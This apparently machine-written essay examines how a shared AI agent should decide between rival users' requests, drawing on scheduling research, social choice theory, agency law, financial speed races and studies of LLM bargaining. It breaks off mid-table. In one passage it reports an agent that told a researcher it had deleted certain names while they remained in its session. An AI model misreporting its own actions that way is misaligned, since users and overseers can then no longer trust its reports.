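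With a mixed load of 300 tasks, Justitia cut the average completion time by 57.5 per cent compared with VTC, a scheduler that favours whoever has received the least service so far. Some 92 per cent of tasks finished no later than under VTC, and the worst delay was 26 per cent.

*Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (Lee, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes Duru, a system that tracks how far each task has fallen behind and doesn't need to predict how long the task will take. If three tasks compete for three minutes, each is entitled to one minute of computing. If Chloe's task has received only half a minute's worth, its score is 2. Duru serves the task with the highest score first and breaks ties by order of arrival. When memory is full, it can still admit a waiting task whose score has reached 1, which corresponds to a fair share.

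In tests on 15 combinations of model, workload and hardware, Duru lowered the 99th percentile of slowdown by 44.4 per cent on average. Only the worst-treated 1 per cent of tasks are slowed down by more than this level. The system completed between 91.8 and 127.4 per cent as much work as the baseline. In one combination, fairness got worse because tasks with long inputs slowed down others running beside them, which a better queue couldn't prevent.

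Both systems count tasks rather than people, so Ana might gain by splitting her six-minute job into six short ones. More importantly, they divide delay among users. A user whose report arrives a minute late still gets the report, but a user who reaches the clinic a second late gets no appointment. Having a shorter job is also a poor reason to get an appointment. If Ana asks the agent to compare ten clinics before booking and Ben names one, his job is shorter, but his claim to the slot is no stronger.

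A scheduler can still unintentionally determine who gets the slot, because the task that finishes first books first. An operator can prevent this by scheduling the computing with a system like Justitia or Duru and applying a separate ordering rule just before the agent books anything scarce.

### Rank and weighted sums

Rank is easiest to defend inside an organisation. If a surgeon and an administrator at one hospital ask a shared agent for the same room, the hospital can reasonably put the surgeon first, because both work under rules it sets and can change. Ana, Ben and Chloe are strangers with no shared employer, so the operator would have to invent a ranking for them. Whether a model follows the ranking it is given needs to be tested separately.

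An agent can apply rank strictly, so that the surgeon always gets the room, or it can use the weighted sum of utilities that Muses-Bench proposes, which lets a strong need outweigh a modest difference in rank. Suppose the surgeon's weight is 2 and the administrator's is 1. If the room is worth 5 to the surgeon and 8 to the administrator, the weighted values are 10 and 8, and the surgeon gets it. If it is worth 12 to the administrator, the administrator gets it.

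The agent still has to learn what the room is worth to each person, on a scale that allows comparison. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, study an agent that learns what several people want by watching them. In one version, they put everyone on the same scale by assuming that each person's utilities for all the options add up to 1. The agent can then maximise either the total utility or the utility of whoever does worst.

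Either way, people have a reason to mislead the agent. Suppose it books a shared dinner at the average of the times people ask for. Ana wants 6 o'clock and Ben wants 8, so honest answers produce a dinner at 7. If Ben asks for 10, he gets 8. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that when people may have any preferences at all, a rule without lotteries that nobody can gain by manipulating must either allow only two outcomes or let one person decide. Lotteries add little, since one that nobody can gain by manipulating can only mix rules of these two kinds. Drawing a random person to choose is one such mixture, which is why the random order of users in the clinic lottery encourages honest lists.

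In a second paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020), Fickinger, Critch and colleagues point to Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft designed to learn from its users on Twitter. Within 24 hours of its release in 2016, pranksters had trained it to make racist remarks, partly by sending it extreme messages. The same thing can happen less visibly when developers train a model on people's ratings. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that raters become strategic once they understand how developers combine their answers.

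One remedy is to learn from choices that have consequences for the person making them. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues calculate the effect for three people who vote on three options, with ties broken at random. When a vote matters only through its influence on the agent, a third of the possible preferences give someone a reason to vote dishonestly. When people also bear the consequences of their own choice, and care about them as much as about what the agent does, the proportion falls to a ninth. By this reasoning, Chloe's flight ticket is better evidence than her description of the trip, because she bought the ticket before anyone offered priority to travellers.

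A rule that ignored everyone's wishes would give nobody a reason to lie, but it would be useless. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) therefore also requires the rule to choose what the participants want when they all want the same thing.

### When users hold different beliefs

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, study how an agent should weight users who disagree about facts. They assume that the agent's plan should be Pareto-optimal, meaning that nobody could improve it for one user without making it worse for another, and that each user judges the plan by their own beliefs. They prove that the agent must then shift weight over time towards the user whose beliefs better predict what it observes.

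Their example is about a cake, but the same numbers apply to two concert tickets that the agent will receive tomorrow. Ana and Ben each value the pair of tickets at 30, one ticket at 20 and none at 0. Ana is 90 per cent sure that it will rain tomorrow, and Ben is 90 per cent sure that it won't. The concert is indoors, so neither cares about the weather.

If the agent gives Ana and Ben one ticket each, each gets a value of 20. Having both tickets is worth 30 to either of them. Suppose the agent instead promises both tickets to Ana if it rains and both to Ben if it doesn't. Ana thinks the chance of rain is 90 per cent, while Ben thinks it is 10 per cent. Each therefore expects a value of 27 from this plan and prefers it to an even split.

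To see where the shifting weights come from, start with a fixed weight for each user, *w*ₐ for Ana and *w*ᵦ for Ben. The agent may toss a coin between plans, so it can achieve any mixture of their expected results. It follows that every Pareto-optimal plan maximises some weighted sum of what Ana expects and what Ben expects. Writing *A* for Ana's utility and *B* for Ben's, the sum is

*w*ₐ(0.9 *A* in rain + 0.1 *A* in dry weather) + *w*ᵦ(0.1 *B* in rain + 0.9 *B* in dry weather).

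The agent will know the weather before it hands out the tickets, so it can maximise the rain terms and the dry terms separately. If it rains, it maximises 0.9*w*ₐ*A* + 0.1*w*ᵦ*B*. If it stays dry, it maximises 0.1*w*ₐ*A* + 0.9*w*ᵦ*B*. With starting weights of a half each, the options score as follows:

| | Both to Ana | One each | Both to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 13.5 | 10 | 1.5 |
| Dry | 1.5 | 10 | 13.5 |

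After rain, Ana's weight is nine times Ben's, because she gave rain nine times the probability that he did. If she also gives the next day's weather nine times the probability he does, the ratio grows to 81 to 1. In general, the agent multiplies each user's starting weight by the probability that user gave to everything the agent has observed. If users share the same beliefs, these probabilities are equal and the users' relative weights never change. The agent then maximises a sum with fixed weights, as in an older result by the economist John Harsanyi. Critch and Russell show that no fixed weights could give both users the 27 they expect here.

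The theorem doesn't fix the starting weights. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), an earlier paper on the same result, points out that a plan that serves one person and ignores the other is also Pareto-optimal.

Whether users would accept the shifting weights as fair depends partly on what they have agreed to. Two companies that own an agent together might accept them as a bet that each expects to win. But Critch and Russell assume that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree, which is unlikely among strangers who use the same booking app. If the agent puts Ben behind Ana at the clinic because she has been better at predicting cancellations, he could fairly object that he needs the appointment as much as before. Critch and Russell also acknowledge that the arrangement works only if people stick to it after losing their bets, and Ben can switch to another agent.

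Even if both users agreed in advance, their agreement may not count for much. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) distinguish between trades based on different tastes and trades based on conflicting beliefs. If Alice prefers apples and Bob prefers bananas, swapping fruit makes both better off. But if two people bet on the price of oil, at least one of them is wrong about the odds. They therefore suggest also requiring that there be a single belief under which everyone would still want the deal.

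The ticket plan fails this condition. Ana prefers it to an even split only if the chance of rain is above two thirds, and Ben only if it is below one third. Whatever the weather, the plan produces a total utility of 30, whereas one ticket each produces 40. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) goes further and argues that agreement has no moral authority when people reach it for conflicting reasons.

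Defenders can reply that adults are allowed to make bets and that an agent should not overrule them. That is a good argument for letting users choose such a plan explicitly, but a weak one for making it the default, especially since users could also gain by misreporting their beliefs.

### Paying for priority

Payment can make exaggeration expensive. Suppose the appointment is worth 60 dollars to Chloe, 40 to Ana and 25 to Ben. The agent asks for sealed bids, gives the slot to the highest bidder and charges the second-highest bid. If all three bid honestly, Chloe gets it for 40 dollars. Ana could win by bidding 70, but she would then pay 60 dollars for something worth 40 to her. Chloe can't lower her price by bidding less, and she loses the slot if she bids below 40.

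This auction is a simple case of the VCG mechanism, named after the economists Vickrey, Clarke and Groves. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues note that such mechanisms encourage honesty by charging each person for the loss their behaviour causes others. Chloe pays 40 dollars, which equals what Ana loses by not getting the slot. Gibbard's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the auction assumes that people value money in a regular way, which excludes some of the preferences the theorem allows.

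The auction gives the slot to the user who will pay most, who may not be the one who needs it most. If Chloe has only 30 dollars to spare, Ana wins the slot for 30 dollars, even though Chloe flies tonight. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues observe that willingness to pay is a poor guide to utility when people's wealth differs. This objection is stronger for medical care than for a restaurant table. Having users bid with an internal currency they can't buy, as the food banks do, avoids much of the objection.

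Somebody also has to receive the money. If it goes to the losing bidders, Ana has a reason to raise her bid to just below Chloe's, which increases what Chloe pays her. If the operator keeps it, the operator profits from conflicts between its users and has less reason to prevent them.

AI companies already sell priority for computing. Lee, Hu and colleagues surveyed the main options:

| Tier | What the customer gets | Examples |
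|---|---|---|
| Priority | Preferential service with shorter delays | Azure, Google, AWS |
| Standard | Shared capacity, with speed that depends on demand | Google, AWS |
| Flex | A discount for accepting longer delays | Google, AWS |
| Batch | A discount for bulk work with no immediate answer | Together AI, Alibaba |

Customers can also rent chips for their exclusive use or reserve a guaranteed amount of capacity. These tiers are fairly easy to defend when customers are buying only speed. A company that needs a thousand documents summarised by the morning can pay less and leave the chips free for someone in a hurry.

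Priority subscriptions become harder to defend when faster processing lets a subscriber get something scarce. Suppose Ana and Chloe want the same appointment. Ana's request takes 8 seconds to process on a standard subscription, and Chloe's takes 2 on a priority one. Ana asks at 9:00:00 and Chloe at 9:00:05, but Chloe's request is ready at 9:00:07, one second before Ana's. Chloe gets the appointment, although the operator advertised only faster answers. An operator could also sell the head start openly, as the blockchain network Arbitrum does by auctioning access to an express lane.

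An operator that doesn't want to sell appointments this way can keep its paid tiers and still decide between competing bookings by when users asked or what they need. If it does want to sell them, it should say so before anyone subscribes. Ana may have agreed to slower answers without realising that she had also agreed to lose an appointment to another customer of the same agent.

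## The view that one agent should not serve rivals without their consent

Some people think an agent that works for Ana, Ben and Chloe at once has a conflict of interest that no ordering rule can resolve, even a published one, because the agent gives advice as well as submitting requests. Suppose Ana asks whether to take the 100-dollar room now or look around for an hour. An agent that worked only for her and knew that two more buyers were coming would tell her to hurry. A shared agent that knows this only because Ben and Chloe confided in it must either keep quiet, which lets Ana down, or use their requests against them. It faces that choice whatever order it later books the rooms in. On this view, rivals should have separate agents unless each of them knowingly agrees to share one.

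The conflict is sharper when people bid against each other. If Ana will pay up to $100,000 for a house and Ben asks the same agent what to offer for it, the most useful answer is just over $100,000, and the agent can't give it without betraying Ana. Michigan Realtors' *Divided Loyalties* (2020) describes a buyer named Abdel-Hak, whose agent also represented the winning buyer without telling Abdel-Hak. He claimed that he could have bought a property worth $700,000 for $500,000 if not for the agent's actions.

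### What the law asks of a shared agent

American courts often rely on the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), which summarises the duties of human agents. Agents must act loyally for the principal's benefit. They may not deal with the principal on behalf of an adverse party, help the principal's competitors, or use the principal's confidential information for anyone else. The rules on adverse parties and competitors fit Ana and Ben only loosely, since both are dealing with the clinic rather than with each other, and a court might not regard two patients as competitors. The duty of confidence fits better because it forbids the agent to use Ben's news for Ana.

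Principals can consent to conduct that would otherwise breach these duties. The agent must seek consent in good faith, deal fairly, and disclose every fact it knows or should know that would reasonably affect the principal's judgment. The consent must also cover a specific act, or a type of act the principal could expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. A clause in the terms of service that permitted every possible conflict would probably fail this last requirement.

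Lawyers have a more detailed rule. Under the American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.7, which most states follow in some form, a conflict exists when representing one client is directly adverse to another, or when there is a significant risk that a lawyer's other duties will materially limit what the lawyer does for a client. The lawyer may continue only if each affected client gives informed consent, confirmed in writing, and the lawyer reasonably believes they can serve them all competently and diligently. Even with consent, a lawyer may not represent two clients who are making claims against each other in the same proceeding.

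The Association's comments on the rule add that economic competition alone is not ordinarily a conflict, so one lawyer can represent two rival restaurants in unrelated cases. By that standard, an AI agent serving both Ana and Ben would need their consent only when they wanted the same appointment.

Suppose Ana agrees to share the agent and Ben refuses. If the agent drops Ben because he asked second, it is in effect applying time priority. If it drops both, neither gets help and a stranger may take the slot. A consent rule must therefore also specify who keeps the agent when someone refuses.

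### Two brokers in one firm

An operator might answer that Ana and Ben already have separate agents, because each deals with a separate copy of the model. Courts have considered a similar argument about estate agents. In *Rivkin v. Century 21 Teran Realty LLC* (New York Court of Appeals, 2008), Oleg Rivkin had offered $75,000 for a lakeside house listed at $100,000. Meanwhile, a co-owner of his broker's firm was advising a couple who offered the full price, which the sellers accepted. Rivkin had been willing to pay that much, and he later learned that the winning offer had come through the same firm.

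He lost the case. Applying the New York ruling, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit (2008) explained that one broker may not represent rival bidders for a property without telling them and getting their consent, but two brokers in the same firm may each represent one of the bidders without doing so. Each broker earns a commission only if their own client buys, so each has a strong reason to fight for that client.

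California is stricter about dual agency, in which one firm represents both the buyer and the seller. The National Association of Realtors' *How far does an agent's fiduciary duty extend* describes a case in which a buyer found that a Malibu house was much smaller than listed. The buyer's and seller's salespeople worked under the same broker, and a state appeal court held that each salesperson owed duties to both buyer and seller. California's Supreme Court upheld that result in 2016. The American Bar Association has a similar rule for lawyers, which generally extends one lawyer's conflict of interest to everyone in the firm.

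The New York reasoning does not apply well to AI, because copies of a model earn no commission. The operator collects the same subscription whether Ana or Ben gets the appointment, so Ana's copy will try to get it for her only if its training and instructions make it do so. Stern and Greenwood also suggest in *From Fine Print to Machine Code* that the company may be the only agent the law recognises. If so, Ana and Ben share one agent even when they use separate sessions.

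Copies of an agent also share its habits, so both may recommend the same hotel even if a control stops Ana's copy from reading Ben's request. A rush into one token, like that of the cryptocurrency trading agents, could happen without the copies exchanging any messages.

### Two exceptions to the ban on trading ahead

FINRA's ban on trading ahead of customers' orders has one exception based on the customer's consent and another for traders who don't know about the customer's order. Both exceptions concern a firm that competes with its own customers, so they apply directly to an operator that wants the same hotel room as a user, but only by analogy to two users who want the same room.

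The consent exception applies to institutions and to orders, including those from individuals, of at least 10,000 shares that are worth $100,000 or more. The firm must tell the customer in writing, when they open an account and every year afterwards, that it may trade ahead, and give them a meaningful chance to opt in to the ban's protection for all or part of an order. If the customer doesn't opt in, FINRA lets the firm treat that as consent. This is reasonable for a pension fund with its own traders, but Ana may never have read the notice.

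The firm can instead explain the arrangement orally before a particular order and get the customer's consent. It must record who consented, and the consent must show that the customer understood the terms. This version is a better model for ordinary users, and software can ask for consent in seconds.

The second exception requires an *information barrier*, a control that stops one part of a firm or system from seeing requests held by another part. A trading desk that can't learn of another desk's customer orders may keep trading for the firm at prices that would have satisfied those orders. For shares listed on American exchanges, the exception can cover a market-making desk, which continually offers to buy and sell, if the firm tells customers how the arrangement works. For shares traded off-exchange, it doesn't cover market-making desks.

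A barrier prevents the firm from exploiting a customer's order, but the customer can still lose. If the operator's travel department buys the 100-dollar room without knowing about Ana, she still pays 120, as she would if it had known. Barriers therefore resolve the complaint about misused confidences but not the complaint about who buys first. Requiring the operator to buy last would resolve both.

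### Can a user understand the bargain?

An agent that books Ana's appointment as soon as she asks has nothing to disclose, because Ben hasn't asked yet. Consent matters more when requests stay open, for example when all three users ask the agent to watch for a cancellation at the clinic. Before accepting Ben's request, the agent could tell him that one other person is waiting and that it will serve them in order of arrival. He could then agree or phone the clinic himself.

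Even from this short notice, Ben learns that somebody else wants the slot, and he may phone at once to get it before Ana. If the agent treats Ana's request as confidential, it would need her permission to mention it, even without her name. So the operator has to get at least some consent before anyone knows who the rivals will be.

Users can't easily judge whether to consent in advance because they don't know how often their requests compete with other users' requests. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, warn that people may believe they alone control an agent while "shadow principals", such as its provider or advertisers, also influence it. People using a private chat window could be equally unaware of rival users. The operator could help by telling Ana, for example, that three of her last 200 bookings conflicted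 with a rival's request and that she lost one of the three. She could weigh that record against the convenience of the service, which a clause about possible conflicts wouldn't let her do.

Those figures should come from the operator's records, not from the model. Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that AI agents can't reliably report what they know or have done. They cite an agent that told a researcher it had deleted certain names. It had removed them from a memory file, but they were still in the session it was using. An agent could be wrong in the same way when it tells Ana that it knows nothing about Ben's request.

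Disclosure can still help. *Understanding In-House Transactions* presents a model of home sales in which agents can steer buyers towards their own firm's listings even when other firms have better ones. Steering is harder when buyers know more about the agents' incentives. A home buyer can respond by looking at other listings, but Ana would need another agent with better terms.

### RealPage and the shared algorithm

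Rival landlords in the United States have used the same RealPage software, which recommends rents. In August 2024 the Justice Department sued the company, alleging that competing landlords shared private data through the software and used it to align their prices.

The settlement lets competing landlords keep using the software but limits how it uses their data. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), when the software recommends a rent to a landlord, it may generally use only that landlord's private data and public information. When RealPage trains the underlying models, it may use other owners' private data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases. The models also must not identify geographic effects below the state level.

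An AI operator could adopt both kinds of barrier. Ana's copy would have no access to Ben's current requests, and the operator would keep recent requests out of training. Otherwise, the model might learn from Ben's bookings which clinic releases cancelled appointments at nine, and use that for Ana. How long the operator should wait before training on a request depends on how long the information in it stays useful. The Justice Department notes that the most common lease length is 12 months, whereas news of a free appointment is useless a day after the appointment. Ana's habit of booking the same hotel every December stays useful for years.

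The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) also generally bars RealPage from sharing one landlord's private data with another through the software, even in aggregated or anonymous form. Such a ban would cover a count of how many users want rooms tonight, which Senator Warner's draft bill may not cover.

A federal judge approved the settlement in May (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage admitted no wrongdoing. In a separate case brought by renters, a court in Tennessee approved settlements of nearly $360 million in October (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The landlords who settled deny wrongdoing, and Angeion Group's official settlement site does not list RealPage among the settling defendants. Other cases continue. A group of states says the federal deal doesn't resolve its claims (Law360,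 *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). In Washington, D.C., a judge has cancelled the March 2027 trial date for the city's suit (Law360, *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*).

The case differs from the clinic because the landlords chose the shared software, and the people it allegedly harmed were renters. The landlords' consent didn't answer the charge, because the government treated their agreements as the offence. Consent can excuse an agent's divided loyalty towards its users, but the users can't consent on behalf of outsiders. If Ana, Ben and Chloe agreed to share an agent that never let them bid against each other for a house, the seller would lose out, and competition law might treat them as a bidding ring.

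### Separate agents still race

Critics of separation reply that it only moves the question of who is served first somewhere else. Suppose the operator gives Ana, Ben and Chloe separate copies with a perfect barrier between them, and each copy checks the clinic's website once a second for an hour. The clinic receives 10,800 checks instead of the 3,600 that one shared agent would have made. When a slot appears, it goes to whichever copy happens to check next.

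The operator influences which copy that is, because it decides how often each copy may check and how long each waits for a free chip. It therefore still needs a rule for the order in which it serves them. Cheong and colleagues list slowing down lower-paying users without telling them as one way a provider could betray its users. Stocker and Lehr ask whether competition between agents will become an arms race that favours those with more computing power, data and skill.

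Supporters of separation can accept all this and still prefer a race between agents from different companies, because if Ana's agent then beats Ben's, nobody who owed Ben loyalty has worked against him. But there may be too few companies for each person to use a different one. If three providers had equal market shares and people chose among them independently, the chance that Ana, Ben and Chloe all used different ones would be only 22 per cent.

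### What separation costs

Separate agents can also miss arrangements that would suit everyone. Suppose the clinic has appointments at 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. Ana can come only at 9, while Ben prefers 9 but could manage 5. A shared agent can book Ana at 9 and Ben at 5. If separate copies of the agent race for the 9 o'clock slot and are equally fast, Ben's copy gets it half the time, and Ana is left without an appointment even though Ben could have come at 5.

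A similar concern appears in *Douglas Elliman LLC v Tretter*, where the New York Court of Appeals recalled an earlier ruling that a stricter duty of loyalty would "unreasonably restrain" brokers from finding new clients at open houses. People may also want a joint agent, and the American Law Institute recognises that two or more principals can appoint one together.

An operator could keep much of the benefit by using separate components to advise users and to assign slots. Each user's copy would keep that user's confidences and pass only the acceptable times to a booking component, which would assign the slots under a published ordering rule. Ana and Ben would then be agreeing to share a booking clerk, which is easier to understand than sharing an adviser. But Ben does better by claiming he can only come at 9, and a copy loyal to him alone has a reason to suggest it.

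## Does being early or fast earn priority?

If Ana asks for a clinic's last appointment five seconds before Chloe, a first-come, first-served rule gives it to Ana. People who favor allocating by lottery or need think such a short lead earns her no priority. The two sides disagree about what arriving early measures.

In a physical queue, arriving early shows effort and patience. Someone who camps outside a ticket office gives up a night's sleep, and probably wants the ticket more than someone who arrives at nine. Ana, whose request reached the agent five seconds before the next one, gave up nothing to be first and may just have better equipment.

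### Whether a place in the queue is a claim

John and Millum (2020) argue in *First Come, First Served?* that waiting longer does not in itself strengthen anyone's claim. Suppose a government announces that it will hand out a scarce flu drug and will decide the rules by the end of the week. Frightened people start queuing at once. John and Millum doubt that the government must give any weight to who came first.

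They also compare two supermarket shoppers with a few items each. One pushes in front of a customer with a full cart, and the other uses the express checkout. Both pay before a customer who arrived earlier, but most people resent only the one who pushes in. If arriving early created a right to go first, both shoppers would violate it.

On this account, pushing in is wrong because it breaks the rules of a scheme that others follow and that benefits everyone. An organisation that sets up a queue should also keep its own rules, so if the operator promised to serve comparable requests in order of arrival, it owes Ana the appointment. But the promise doesn't show that the operator chose a good rule.

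John and Millum judge that choice by efficiency, equality and fairness. The argument from equality works best for long waits. Suppose six patients wait 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 days for a kidney. If a later patient overtakes an earlier one, the waits might become 0, 1, 3, 2, 0 and 3. They still total nine days but are less equal. This is a good reason to respect a waiting list, but it does little to justify ranking Ana above Chloe, because waiting five seconds harms nobody.

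They argue that a queue can be as fair as a lottery under two conditions. Whoever runs the queue must have no reason to expect any particular person to come first, and people's places must not depend on their fixed characteristics. Their example is a hospital where each patient can press a button to call a nurse for non-urgent help. A queue run through an app on everybody's phone fails the first condition if the operator can predict whose equipment will put them first.

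John and Millum imagine a refreshments table outside a meeting room, where the organiser can't tell who will reach the tea first. Hersch and Rowe reply in *Lotteries, Queues, and Bottlenecks* that the organiser's ignorance is not enough to justify serving whoever arrives first, because anyone keen on tea can sit by the door. An AI agent can easily do the equivalent by checking a website every second for weeks.

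Their main proposal is to separate scarcity from bottlenecks. In a bottleneck, such as a supermarket checkout, everybody gets served eventually, and a queue works well because it shares the waiting time fairly. Under scarcity, some people will never get the good, but a lottery can at least share the chance of getting it. By this test, the clinic should use a queue for routine check-ups that everyone will have within a month and a lottery for its last appointment before a holiday. The hotel fits neither category, because all three users get rooms immediately but pay different prices.

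The distinction explains why time priority seems natural in some cases and arbitrary in others. It doesn't entirely rule out queues when goods are scarce. John and Millum note that a lottery requires people to arrive in batches, and that a bakery would serve its customers more slowly if it held a draw every twenty minutes.

### What the race for speed costs

Financial markets offer the best evidence of what happens when the fastest request wins. Most exchanges process orders one at a time. When the price of a share index changes in Chicago, the price of a related fund in New York is briefly out of date, and the first trader to act on the difference profits. In 2010, a private company completed a $300 million cable between the two cities, one of the investments described in *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015). The cable cut a message's round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13.

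Budish and colleagues, who proposed batch auctions for exchanges, regard this race as a result of bad market design. Between 2005 and 2011, the typical duration of the price gaps they studied fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the profit from each gap hardly changed. Traders' spending on speed therefore affected who made the profit far more than how much profit there was.

Ordinary trading records show only the winners of such races. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) covers the losers too, using London Stock Exchange messages that include failed attempts to trade or cancel. The sample contained 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days in 2015, according to *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER).

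Aquilina and colleagues found about one race a minute in each FTSE 100 share. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second and made up about a fifth of trading volume. The six most active firms accounted for more than 80 per cent of wins and losses. An average race was worth only about half the smallest possible price change, but the researchers estimate that races cost investors about 0.5 basis points, or 5 cents for every $1,000 traded. Worldwide, that comes to roughly $5 billion a year.

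The researchers observed the frequency of races directly but extrapolated the worldwide cost from one exchange. They also estimate that a market without such races would reduce the cost of trading by 17 per cent, though they did not observe this in a redesigned market. Defenders of fast trading reply that it makes markets more efficient and trading partners easier to find.

That defence doesn't easily apply to the hotel. If Ana pays for a faster connection to get ahead of Ben, she saves 20 dollars and he pays 20 more. If Ben then upgrades too, the upgrades cancel out and both have larger phone bills. Their race neither helps the hotel set a better price nor creates another room.

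### Booking sites and scalpers

In many countries, scalpers book free appointments with public authorities as soon as they appear online, then sell them to people who need them. *How to Avoid Black Markets for Appointments with Online Booking Systems* (Hakimov, Heller, Kübler and Kurino, 2021) studies this problem on the sites that authorities use for visa interviews, driving licences and passport renewals.

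Checking names at the appointment doesn't stop scalpers. A scalper books under a false name, finds a buyer, cancels the booking and immediately rebooks the slot in the buyer's name. This works because the slot goes to the first request after a cancellation, and the scalper knows exactly when the cancellation will happen.

The researchers propose that the site instead collect requests for a set period and then allocate the slots by lottery. Cancelled slots go into a later draw, so the scalper can't pass one to a particular buyer. The scalper could enter the buyer in the draw, but the buyer can enter without paying anyone. Their theory predicts that scalpers profit under first come, first served when demand is high enough, and that the batch system drives them out. Laboratory experiments confirmed both predictions.

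A laboratory experiment can isolate the effect of the booking rule more cleanly than a comparison of two real offices could, but it can't show how professional scalpers would adapt over several years. The remedy also depends on checking names, which restaurants seldom do, so a scalper who wins a table in a draw could still sell it.

### Selling the head start

Arbitrum, a blockchain network that used to process transactions strictly in order of arrival, tried to end its speed race by selling faster access. Since April 2025, its Timeboost system has auctioned each minute's use of an express lane to the highest bidder, who pays the second-highest bid. Everybody else's transactions wait an extra 200 milliseconds before the network processes them in order of arrival.

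*The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization* (Messias and Ferreira Torres, 2025) analysed 494,608 of these auctions, with data up to April 2026. Two trading firms, Selini Capital and Wintermute, and a reseller called Kairos won 99.74 per cent of them. The auctions attracted an average of 2.43 bids each. The winners used the lane in only about a tenth of blocks (the groups in which the network records transactions), but everyone else's transactions still waited.

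The auctions raised about $7.1 million for the organisation that governs Arbitrum. But once Kairos began winning most of the auctions in early 2026, the two trading firms increasingly bought access from it instead of bidding against each other. The average price per minute fell from between $10 and $30 to less than $6.

Arbitrum also hoped to reduce failed transactions, which are often attempts to seize an opportunity that somebody else has just taken. About 30 per cent of express-lane transactions still failed. Across the whole network, the failure rate fell slightly, from 13.83 per cent before Timeboost's launch to 12.61 per cent after it. This comparison can't show whether Timeboost caused the drop, since the mix of users and trades may also have changed.

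Kairos is especially relevant to an agent with several principals because it sends many customers' transactions through the same fast lane. In one block, it sent six transactions; the first two succeeded and the other four failed. When Messias and Ferreira Torres replayed each of the six alone at the start of the block, all of them succeeded. They conclude that Kairos handles its customers' transactions separately, without checking whether one will make another fail. The customers whose transactions failed didn't have to pay Kairos, but the fast lane they chose had put them behind their own rivals.

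An auction therefore makes people compete with money instead of speed. The winners might be less concentrated if the prize were a restaurant table, since few diners want one every minute. But resellers do, and an operator that auctioned first place among its users could expect to attract them.

### When the seller is also an AI

Going first may help more when an AI agent chooses among the offers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents dealt with agents for restaurants and building contractors. The customers' agents chose the first offer between 60 and 100 per cent of the time and almost never chose the third. The researchers put the advantage of responding first at 10 to 30 times, but in the mildest case GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor's offer 60 per cent of the time and the third 13.3 per cent, a ratio of 4.5.

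In a test with identical businesses, position in the search results made little difference to the strongest models' choices, so they weren't just picking the top result. If the offers that arrived at different times were also identical, an agent lost nothing by taking the first one. The bias toward the first offer does harm when a better offer comes later.

In a worked example from *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), a selling agent received similar opening bids from several buyers and settled with an early bidder whose budget was $25.40, though another buyer could have paid $40.11. It captured 1.5 per cent of the available gain. An agent trained to bargain held out for better bids and captured 84.7 per cent. Training can apparently overcome the habit of settling early, at least in a task where the reward depends on price.

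More recent models still react strongly to whoever goes first, though in a different way. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) set up a market with 11 buyers and 11 sellers, each with a private limit price. They ran it ten times each with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The first offer influenced the opening offers on both sides of the market. This is surprising for the opposing side, whose agents could have opened with any price and changed it later.

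With GPT-5.4, the effect was extreme. In all but one case, the side that moved second opened at its own limit price, which would have left it with no profit. With GPT-5.4 mini, the pattern was partly reversed, and in some runs the first side opened at its limit instead. The software chose at random which agent acted next, so these effects came from order, not speed. They concern only opening offers and don't prove that the first side earned more in the end.

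Two other studies from 2026 examined bargaining between one buyer and one seller. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* varied the seller's opening price for GPT and Gemini models. Higher opening prices generally led to higher final prices, and final prices were lowest when the buyer made the first offer. Because the researchers set the opening prices, this is good evidence that opening prices affected final prices.

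*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.911 between the quantity in a buyer's opening offer and the final quantity, across 1,080 negotiations. Much of this is because some buyers needed more goods than others. Among buyers of the same type, the correlation was only 0.31 to 0.35. When sellers opened, the overall correlation was 0.164, so going first doesn't help both sides equally.

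The order in which options are listed seems to matter less than the order in which offers arrive. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) had models choose between two similar products and found that GPT-4o picked the first-listed one in 56.3 per cent of trials. Being listed first was worth at most 3.2 per cent of the price for models that took price into account, but more than 80 per cent for two models that largely ignored price.

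None of the 2026 experiments repeats the Magentic test on newer models, so it is unclear whether newer models still favour the first offer they receive by a factor of ten. If a hotel's AI agent did, Ana could get a room ahead of Ben because the agent they share sent her offer first, even if Ben offered more. An operator can reduce this risk by sending rival offers together, but the hotel's agent still has to read one of them first.

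### What people call fair

Moral philosophers might reject serving people in order of arrival while most users accept it. Filleul and Racine (2025), in *Envisioning a Living Ethics Approach to the Allocation of Scarce Resources*, criticise a proposal to serve the newest referrals first at a mental health centre, partly because experts had deduced it from theory. Surveys at least record the views of people other than the experts.

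The best-known result comes from *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (1986). Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler telephoned residents of two Canadian cities and asked how a football team should sell tickets to a game in unusually high demand.

| Method | Most fair | Least fair |
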